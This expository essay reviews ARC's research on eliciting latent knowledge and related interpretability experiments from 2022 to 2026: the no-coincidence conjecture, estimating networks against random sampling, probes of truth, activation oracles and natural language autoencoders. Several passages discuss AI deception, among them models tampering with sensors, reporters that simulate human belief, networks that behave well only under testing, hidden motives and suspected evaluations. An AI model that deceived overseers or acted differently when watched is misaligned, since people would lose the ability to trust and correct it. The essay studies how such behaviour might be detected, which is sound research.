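Even with a good definition of an explanation, someone still has to find one. In one of ARC's toy problems, a predictor forecasts the readings of two sensors on a 100-by-100 Game of Life grid, at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75). In the trusted cases, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled between them. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it covers the 50 cells in 200 steps. In a new case, two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart. The readings look as if one glider caused them, but the normal explanation does not apply.

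Christiano worked through an example in *Finding gliders in the Game of Life* (2022). People who know about gliders can give the explanation, but ARC needs an algorithm that finds it in the predictor's weights. Christiano thought there was a good chance this step would be impossible.

Christiano's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022) uses primality testing to raise a further problem. A program may produce the same output in two different ways that are hard to tell apart. To test whether n is prime, the Fermat test picks a number a and checks whether dividing aⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Every prime passes unless a is a multiple of it. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every a that shares no factor with it. This is because 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than 3, 11 and 17.

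Mathematicians can tell 561 from a prime by looking more closely at the calculation. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave 1. But this check relies on a fact about square roots that Fermat's test doesn't use and that somebody had to discover. Someone could therefore know exactly how Fermat's test works without having an efficient way to tell primes from the composite numbers that pass it.

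If safe diamonds and tampering were related like this, and no efficient check existed, gradient descent could not learn the direct translator even from perfect labels. Christiano suspected that this was true of the known cases where he could not see how to find an explanation. Every approach to ELK would then fail on those cases, so they would not count against this one in particular. This reply is reasonable, but it also means that a failure to find explanations might show only that ARC's original problem was too hard.

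### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's confidence that explanations exist comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) describes such a coincidence as a fact that is unexpected on broadly probabilistic grounds. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, mathematicians would expect an explanation, though not necessarily a proof. A trained network's low loss is very surprising compared with a random network's, so ARC expects it to have an explanation too.

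Eric Neyman of ARC turned the principle into a formal statement in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, which are built from gates that never send two different inputs to the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

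- for every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

To see why P is an outrageous coincidence, treat a random circuit as a random shuffling of all the strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is therefore about

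(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 20, this is about 10 to the power of −455,000. Neyman's definition of a random circuit, with n² layers of n three-bit gates, allows fewer than 10 to the power of 70,000 circuits of that size, so we shouldn't expect even one to have property P by chance. Some do have it, such as the circuit that flips every bit, but their obvious structure explains why. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure that explains it, and that a short string is enough to identify that structure.

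The 99 per cent figure matters because at 100 per cent the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every false statement of a certain type has a short proof that it is false. ARC and most complexity theorists doubt this. At 99 per cent, V may accept some circuits that lack property P, as long as they have a structure that could plausibly have produced P.

There seems to be no published proof or refutation of the conjecture as of December 2026. The estimate that makes P outrageous assumes that deep random reversible circuits are indistinguishable from random shufflings, which *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) describes as still wide open. Proving this assumption would also prove that P ≠ NP. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* applies the 99 per cent condition only to random circuits without property P, and shows that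 this slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones under a further plausible assumption.

In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers reported that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One critic argued that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. ARC replied that the principle applies only to facts too surprising to be chance, even after accounting for the number of possibilities searched. Among 1,024 possibilities, each of which can be specified with ten bits, about ten will show a one-in-a-hundred coincidence by chance, and those need no explanation. ARC had also generated small circuits with property P, and each had an obvious structure that explained why the property held. This is weak evidence about large circuits, whose structure could be much harder to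 describe.

The conjecture is precise but hard to settle. ARC thinks that if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Refuting it would also be difficult. One commenter noted that anyone who exhibited a family of counterexamples would have to prove that each circuit in it has property P, and V could accept that proof as the advice. ARC replied that someone might still prove that counterexamples exist without exhibiting any. Critics could make more progress against a specific proposal for V, but ARC has not offered one.

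### Competing with random sampling

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and later stopped working on it directly, though a preface to *A computational no-coincidence principle* calls it "partly load-bearing" for the whole agenda. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a more concrete goal that ARC took up that year, which was to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as by running the network on random inputs.

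This would be most useful for rare disasters. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three things are true of it, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Estimating the probability of catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. If the network's structure shows that the three are independent, we can estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

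The matching sampling principle generalises this. Let θ be the network's weights, x a random input, c a second input that sets the context, and M(c, x) the output. The principle holds that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π not much longer than θ, such that for any tolerance ε,

average over c of (G − E[M(c, x)])² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var[M(c, x)]

where the average E and the variance Var are taken over x. The right-hand side is the error one would expect from 1/ε² random samples, and G may take only about as long as running those samples would. The context is there because otherwise π could simply contain the answer.

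G must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it doesn't extrapolate from the inputs it has tried to those it hasn't. Suppose we estimate from a rough argument that a network with n-bit inputs outputs 0 on average, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator returns only 100/2ⁿ unless π contains a reason for the pattern. This helps guard against a network that behaves well whenever somebody is testing it. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so people could disagree about whether a given algorithm qualifies.

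By 2026 ARC had an algorithm that estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, more efficiently than sampling when the weights are random. ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd have invited outsiders to improve on ARC's methods. But random networks have not learned anything that needs explaining. For trained networks, *Competing with sampling* reports only partial progress, on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. In earlier experiments on small language models, which Jacob Hilton of ARC summarised in a talk on *Low probability estimation*, the best methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs did not use the network's internals.

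It may also be impossible to recover an explanation from a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that analysing the weights would be hopeless against such scrambling in the worst case. ARC instead proposes to watch the network during training and record each structure as it forms, ideally using no more computation than the training does.

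A discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, raises a related difficulty. An explanation of why a network performs well in training could leave out its capacity for scheming, because that capacity may contribute nothing to the performance. The search would have to spend effort on explaining scheming without also explaining every other detail irrelevant to performance. In a 2026 reply, ARC said its answers to most such questions had become much clearer, but not necessarily more comforting.

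### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

In January 2026, ARC released a collection of tiny trained networks that shows how far there is to go. The networks in *AlgZoo* (2026) have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. ARC spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Explanation |
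|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Incomplete |

ARC counts an explanation as complete if it leaves no more surprise, measured in bits, than training put into selecting the network. For the smallest network, ARC checked the signs and sizes of the weights (14 bits), compared pairs of coefficients in four regions of the input space (4 bits), and found that the coefficients nearly cancel in two other regions (about 22 bits). The total of about 40 bits is plausibly what training had to supply. ARC could use this analysis to predict the network's error rate of about one in 13,000, which would have taken tens of thousands of samples to measure.

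Checking regions one by one does not work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC could not turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC said even matching random sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

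This is discouraging, since the largest language models have billions of times as many parameters. But ARC mostly analysed these networks by hand, and it hopes that an algorithm will eventually find explanations much as gradient descent finds weights. *AlgZoo* therefore shows how hard the problem is for people and gives ARC a clear test for any algorithm it develops.

### Whether the new premise is better than the old one

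When Christiano came back to lead ARC in 2026, he wrote in *Returning to ARC* that the plan rests on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thought very likely. The second is that finding an explanation for a behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which he gave less than a 50 per cent chance. He gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He also thought that if the plan was going to fail, there was a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

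ARC has therefore replaced the premise that networks are readable with other premises that it has not yet justified. The new premises are weaker in that an explanation can be as long as the network and make no sense to people, but stronger in that ARC wants to account for all of a network's performance, while a probe needs only one useful feature.

These bets are also easier to test, at least in part. The first has an exact counterpart in the no-coincidence conjecture, although that conjecture concerns circuits and doesn't imply that anyone can find the advice. The matching sampling principle is closer to the second bet. Its general form depends on an undefined word, but researchers can test it on one architecture at a time by comparing an algorithm's errors with those of sampling. An estimator has plainly failed if it has larger errors than sampling on the 432-parameter network, whereas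 an unsuccessful search for a readable concept proves little.

But neither statement is about diamonds. To solve ELK this way, ARC also needs the explanation of trusted cases to stop applying exactly when somebody tampers with the sensors, and to keep applying when the vault defends the diamond in a new way. This hope would replace the assumption of readable representations, but it is still too vague to refute. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set anomaly detection aside while it works on explaining why networks perform well.

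## 2022 to 2026: what experiments on trained networks show

While ARC looked for explanations that people wouldn't need to read, other researchers kept trying to interpret networks directly, mostly language models, which learn to predict text. Their experiments bear mainly on the middle-strength version of the readable-representation assumption, that a simple function of the activations tracks the truth. A few also test whether anyone could distinguish that function from one that tracks what somebody believes.

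### Finding truth by its consistency

A probe normally learns from labels, but people cannot provide reliable labels once a network knows more than they do. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore searched for a network's representation of truth without using labels. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, a constraint they expected few other features in a network to satisfy.

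Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The network processes both while the researchers record its activations. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text and treat the "No" texts in the same way, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting the last word. A linear probe then gives the two texts probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the average, over all questions, of

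[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy that term by giving 0.5 every time, so the right-hand term rewards confidence. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. One that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 1 and 0 has a loss of zero.

Burns and colleagues tried CCS on six models and ten sets of questions, on subjects such as film reviews, news topics and everyday reasoning. These averages leave out one model that had already trained on most of the questions:

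| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 62.8% |
| The model's own answers, balanced between the two options | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained on labels | 83.7% |

CCS beat the balanced answers by 4 points without using the model's output, but it was 12.5 points less accurate than a probe trained on labels. It therefore missed a good deal of the readable information in the activations. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". Burns and colleagues scored whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, and described a way to choose between the two that in principle needs no labels.

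"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tested whether models could be misled by starting each prompt with questions that had wrong answers. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's output from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the CCS probe on the same model stayed accurate (82.1 per cent before, 83.8 per cent after). ELK needs this result, a probe that stays accurate when the model's output gets worse. But the prefix hardly affected most of the other models, so the evidence comes from a single case.

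In a companion essay, Collin Burns considered the harder problem that a network might contain other features that behave like truth, such as one for what a person would believe. Burns argued that there would be only a few, so developers could list them all and work out which one represents the network's own knowledge.

### Other features with the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

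[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

This is the lowest loss possible, whatever h is. They also proved that, for any probe and any set of questions, replacing each probability p with 1 − p on those questions flips the answers but doesn't change a slightly corrected version of the loss.

A linear probe can't express every such rule, and the theorems don't show that training would find a wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Probes that had separated positive from negative reviews fell to 50 per cent accuracy, which is chance, and many of them perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". Some of the 50 CCS runs found the random word and others did not, although the runs differed only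 in the probe's initial weights.

Real data rarely contains such an obvious distraction, so in another experiment the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice about the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion, regardless of what the review said. In a subtler version, the prompt didn't give Alice's opinion of the text and showed only that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies and did fairly well on other topics. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering, two standard methods that don't use consistency, mostly gave the right answers.

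These probes resemble the human simulator because they predict what somebody believes. Farquhar and colleagues were cautious about that interpretation because, in the experiment with stated opinions, a probe could get the same result without representing Alice's beliefs. It could just check whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

They also disagreed with Burns about the number of candidate features. They argued that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, religions, cultures and famous people, and that each set of beliefs may be as consistent as the truth. This argument is plausible, but neither team counted the features.

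Probes trained on labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the truth was present in a simple form, but the attempt to recognise it without labels failed. The experiments support the medium-strength version of the assumption, at least for film reviews and encyclopedia topics, and count against the strongest version.

A follow-up, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), tried to remove the distractions before the search begins. It sorts the text pairs into clusters with similar activations and normalises each cluster separately, which removes features like the random word. This makes the probes more accurate when there is a distraction, but it does not separate what the model knows from what it represents someone else as knowing.

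### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created models whose output differs from their knowledge in a controlled way. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of twelve sets of questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes systematic mistakes if the name is "Bob". For example, when checking addition, a model that sees Bob's name should accept a result whose first digit is one too high, so it should accept 37 + 15 = 62 and reject 37 + 15 = 52.

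The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name. In these prompts, the truth and the model's output agree, so a probe could learn to read either. Testing the probe on prompts with Bob's name, where the two can differ, shows which one it learned.

To score the probes, Mallen and colleagues used a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen false one. A probe that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, a perfect one has 1, and one that always ranks them the wrong way round has 0. They then computed how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour a probe recovers:

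(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor averaged 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, which is about 75 per cent of the gap recovered.

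The results depended on which layer the researchers probed. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each taking the previous layer's activations as input. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. A developer without correct answers for Bob's questions couldn't test every layer on them and keep the best, so Mallen and colleagues proposed using trusted data to pick the earliest layer where the probe performs nearly as well as the best layer's probe.

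CCS did worse. In the harder test, it recovered 54 per cent of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, and 15 per cent when it used all the data, including Bob's. Using data that nobody can label made CCS worse, although the ability to use such data is the main attraction of a method without labels.

Mallen and colleagues also tested a simple form of the anomaly detection that ARC had proposed, without ARC's formal explanations. For each of Alice's easy questions, they listed the scores that probes gave at every layer. They computed the average μ of these lists and a matrix Σ of how the scores vary together, and then measured how unusual a new list x is by

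√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, averaged over the datasets. It might have been detecting Bob's name, which appears in all of his prompts and was absent from the trusted data. But its scores were lower, at roughly 0.75 to 0.90, on the three datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, which is evidence against that explanation.

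Even 0.95 would produce many false alarms if tampering is rare. If the scores for normal and abnormal cases follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 88 per cent of the abnormal cases also flags about 12 per cent of the normal ones. If one plan in a thousand involves tampering, only about one alarm in 140 is genuine.

This is the best early evidence that simple probes can find knowledge that a model's output contradicts. The result may depend partly on how the researchers made the models, since they mostly trained only a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights instead, the best method's score in the harder test fell from 76 to 69 per cent on the models they compared.

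The experiment also separates the truth from what the model will say, but not from what a well-informed person would believe. People know how to add 37 and 15, so a probe that had learned to read "what a careful person would answer" would have matched the answer key on every question, including the hard ones. The test therefore could not have exposed a good human simulator.

### Probes that reverse on negated statements

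Later work tested how well a probe trained on one kind of statement works on other kinds. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters each. They report mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. A "truth direction" is the list of weights such a probe learns.

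At layer 4, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was already almost perfect on new sentences of the same type. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe had an AUROC close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning it consistently scored true sentences below false ones. A probe that detected whether the named city is in the named country would behave like this, because the city is in the country in true plain sentences and in false negated ones.

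By the middle layers, the probe worked on both kinds of sentence. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation came from a direction that flips under negation and how much from one that doesn't. At layer 7, the direction that flips accounted for about 38 per cent and the other for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33 per cent, and after that the direction that doesn't flip accounted for the larger share.

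A developer with only plain sentences would have had no warning of the reversal. The early probe fitted its labels, gave nearly perfect answers in testing and was wrong about almost everything in a slightly different setting, just as ARC feared a reporter might be. Adding negated sentences or using a later layer can fix the problem here, because people know that negation can cause trouble and can label the examples. They may not know which change would cause a reversal in a network with unfamiliar concepts.

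More complicated tasks caused problems that a change of layer did not solve:

- **Counting.** A probe trained to judge how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was there but the simpler task did not reveal where.
- **Arithmetic.** Probes trained on expressions with one operation did much worse on those with two, and worse still on those with three. A probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three.
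- **Instructions.** Asking the model whether a statement was correct changed the truth direction so much that, for simple facts, the old and new directions were almost at right angles. Under such instructions, however, probes trained on one-step arithmetic transferred perfectly to simple facts.

These failures don't all show that knowledge is hard to read. Poulis and colleagues didn't check what the models would answer, so a small model may not have worked out whether a three-step calculation was right. They looked only for linear features at the last token (a word or piece of a word), and they could not rule out an effect of sentence length, which grows with difficulty. The counting result is more informative, because a linear probe could find the answer once it had labels for the right task.

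In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) recorded activations just before models began to answer problems from a school mathematics competition. They trained one set of probes to predict how hard students had found each problem and another to predict how often the model would succeed. They scored each probe by rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe orders the problems perfectly and 0 if its order is unrelated to the correct one. The probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success.

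The score for predicting GPT-OSS-20B's own success from its activations fell from 0.58 to 0.40 when the researchers let the model reason for longer, although it solved more problems. This fits ARC's worry that what people think may be easier to read than what is true, and that the difference may grow with capability. But the measurement favours human difficulty, because the difficulty ratings came from large numbers of students, while Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated the model's success from only five attempts per problem. They also recorded the activations before the model started to reason, so part of the outcome may still have been undecided. When the probes only had to predict whether the majority of five answers would be right, a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 with more reasoning, but a small nonlinear network still reached 0.76. Some of the information was therefore still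 there but had become harder for a linear probe to find.

### Networks that answer questions about activations

A probe answers the one question it trained on, whereas ARC wanted a reporter that answers any question in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do roughly that. The oracle receives a question with placeholders in it. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length:

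h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle then answers in words. It learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions the other model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were requests for the words just before or after the position the activations came from.

An oracle can do well on many such questions without extracting anything from the activations beyond the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) calls this text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that text alone. ARC's human simulator does the same with the predicted video. To show that an oracle does more, an experiment needs questions whose answers are not in the text.

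Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models with secrets. In the Taboo test, each of 20 models had learned to help a user guess a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, which had not been taught a secret. It named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the models' internal activity. In another test, a model had to follow hidden instructions without mentioning them. The oracle found 59 per cent of the instructions, against 52 per cent for the earlier method. This second result is weaker evidence because the prompt contained the instructions in encoded form.

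In another test, the researchers taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as each person's favourite food and sport. They then gave the models a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food. Text inversion could recover only the name. The oracles were right about 14 per cent of the time on openly available models and 35 per cent on Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5 per cent for the open models without oracle training. When asked directly, the open models answered more than 80 per cent of such questions correctly, but their accuracy on rephrased yes-or-no questions was close to chance. Some of the facts may therefore have been missing from the activations the oracle received.

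So some of the oracles' answers did come from inside the models. A reporter that simulated a person reading the text could not have inferred Maria Silva's favourite food, so these tests expose a human simulator better than quirky models do. But the oracles were wrong most of the time, and they gave wrong answers as confidently as right ones because nobody had trained them to express doubt.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the published oracles on new tasks and found more problems. Many answers were too vague to check, and the oracles made up details when asked for them. Text inversion explained many apparent successes. In other cases the oracle, itself a capable language model, may have worked out the answer from its own knowledge.

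To create training data for the oracle, Bauer and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, split a model's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that part. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their new benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions accounted for the largest single gain.

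The original oracle also did better with more context. When asked why a model was about to change course during a calculation, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The model under study scored below 2.10 when it answered the same question after reading the full text.

The answers in this training set come from what the model wrote next, so they are easy to collect and check. But this also means that the oracle learns to predict what the model will write. For latent knowledge, no later text supplies the correct answers.

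Checking whether repeated answers agree can help. On a version of the Taboo test, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3 per cent, but fewer than a fifth of the questions were answered. This filters out random guesses, but a human simulator that makes the same mistake every time would pass.

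*When activation oracles learn not to read* tested whether oracles could recover hidden words. As an extra control, the model under study produced fixed or uninformative text, which removed hints that an oracle might pick up from the conversation. The main finding was that an oracle trained on top of the model hiding the word rarely recovered it, possibly because the oracle inherited the habit of withholding the word. Every oracle had more trouble with models trained more strictly to refuse. A developer who builds a reporter out of the system it is supposed to report on, as ARC proposed, would have to check whether the reporter has inherited such a habit.

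### Explanations scored by reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, which can be trained without a set of correct answers, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written explanation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards both copies for making the reconstruction close to the original.

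A plausible guess from the text gets little reward if it omits other information in the activation. But the setup resembles many of the entries in ARC's prize contest, and ARC's objection about hidden codes also applies, because a hidden code could produce a good reconstruction too.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a model trained to have a hidden motive, which caused dozens of odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An auditor had to find the motive without seeing the training data. With the autoencoders' explanations, the auditor succeeded only 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent without them, even with other tools for looking inside the model. The auditor could rarely guess the motive from behaviour alone, so most of the successes depended on the explanations.

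Anthropic also used the method in cases where nobody knew the answer. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, 16 per cent of the explanations suggested that the model suspected a test, although it never said so. The figure was 26 per cent on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1 per cent in ordinary use, so the explanations don't mention tests indiscriminately. But some of the test scenarios look artificial to people too, and an explanation could reflect that appearance even if the model hadn't concluded that it was being tested.

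Some of the explanations are wrong. According to one, the text contained the words "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. Anthropic's researchers can catch such errors by looking at the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, so they look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an explanation that describes dogs when the text is a baking recipe probably doesn't describe the underlying computation, but nobody can rule out that it does. Without an independent account of what the activation represents, it is hard to prove an explanation either right or wrong.

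### Chess concepts that grandmasters had to learn

These experiments all concern ideas people already have, such as truth, the moon or a favourite food, whereas ARC's hardest cases involve concepts people lack. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human.

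AlphaZero chooses moves by exploring possible continuations. The researchers took positions where it preferred one continuation to another and recorded the activations along both, z⁺ for the better line and z⁻ for the worse. They then looked for the sparsest list of weights v for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step. Such a v is a candidate concept, something that the better line has more of. It has no name, and the researchers didn't have to know what it meant.

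The researchers kept only the candidate concepts that were both teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a less advanced version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether this student chose the same moves as the full program in new positions. They counted a concept as new if activations from AlphaZero's games described it better than activations from human games did.

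Four leading grandmasters then solved a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's choices in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and solved another set. All four did better on the second set. With so few players, practice or luck could account for part of the improvement, but the result suggests that people can learn something from inside a superhuman system that was not already in their own games.

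This result supports ARC's idea of using AI to extend human understanding, and it gives an example of a useful concept in linear form that had no obvious human name. But the researchers had discarded the concepts that another network couldn't learn from a few examples. The study therefore doesn't measure what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire, and ARC's counterexample was about the part they couldn't. The players learned which moves to choose, but nobody could check whether they had learned the network's concept or a different one that recommends the same moves.

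### How the examiners knew the answer

Whether an experiment reaches the case ARC cared about depends on who could have answered the questions without the probe or the reporter.

| Experiment | Source of the correct answers | Could a person have answered from the input alone? |
|---|---|---|
| CCS and its critique | Labelled datasets | Yes |
| Quirky models | Labelled datasets and arithmetic | Yes |
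| Truth directions | Geography and arithmetic | Yes |
| Activation oracles | Secrets and facts that researchers taught the model | Mostly no |
| Autoencoders, hidden motive | A motive that researchers taught the model | Rarely |
| Autoencoders, suspicion of tests | None | Unclear |
| AlphaZero | AlphaZero's own choice of moves | Often not |

None of these experiments involves an ontology mismatch. In most of them, the examiners knew at least as much as the model. Mallen and colleagues explained that in a field where human experts struggle, there would be no correct answers to measure progress against. They used the usual substitute, withholding the answers from the person or probe that has to learn and keeping them for grading. The tests with oracles and hidden motives go further, since someone who sees only the input can't work out the answer. But the researchers planted the secret themselves,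 and they chose one they could describe in a word or a sentence.

Mallen and colleagues mention earlier tests by Fabien Roger and others that are closer to the SmartVault. In these tests, researchers train a model to predict several measurements of an outcome, and train probes only on cases where the measurements are accurate. They then check whether the probes' outputs still match the outcome when the measurements are misleading. This reproduces the last row of the SmartVault table, in which the diamond is gone and the video looks normal, although the researchers again know what happened.

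Only AlphaZero clearly knew more than the people who studied it. The researchers still had good reason to trust its moves, because anyone can play a game to the end and see who wins. The owner of the vault has no such check if a plan has deceived every sensor. The owner would then have to rely on a reporter whose answers nobody has been able to grade in such cases.
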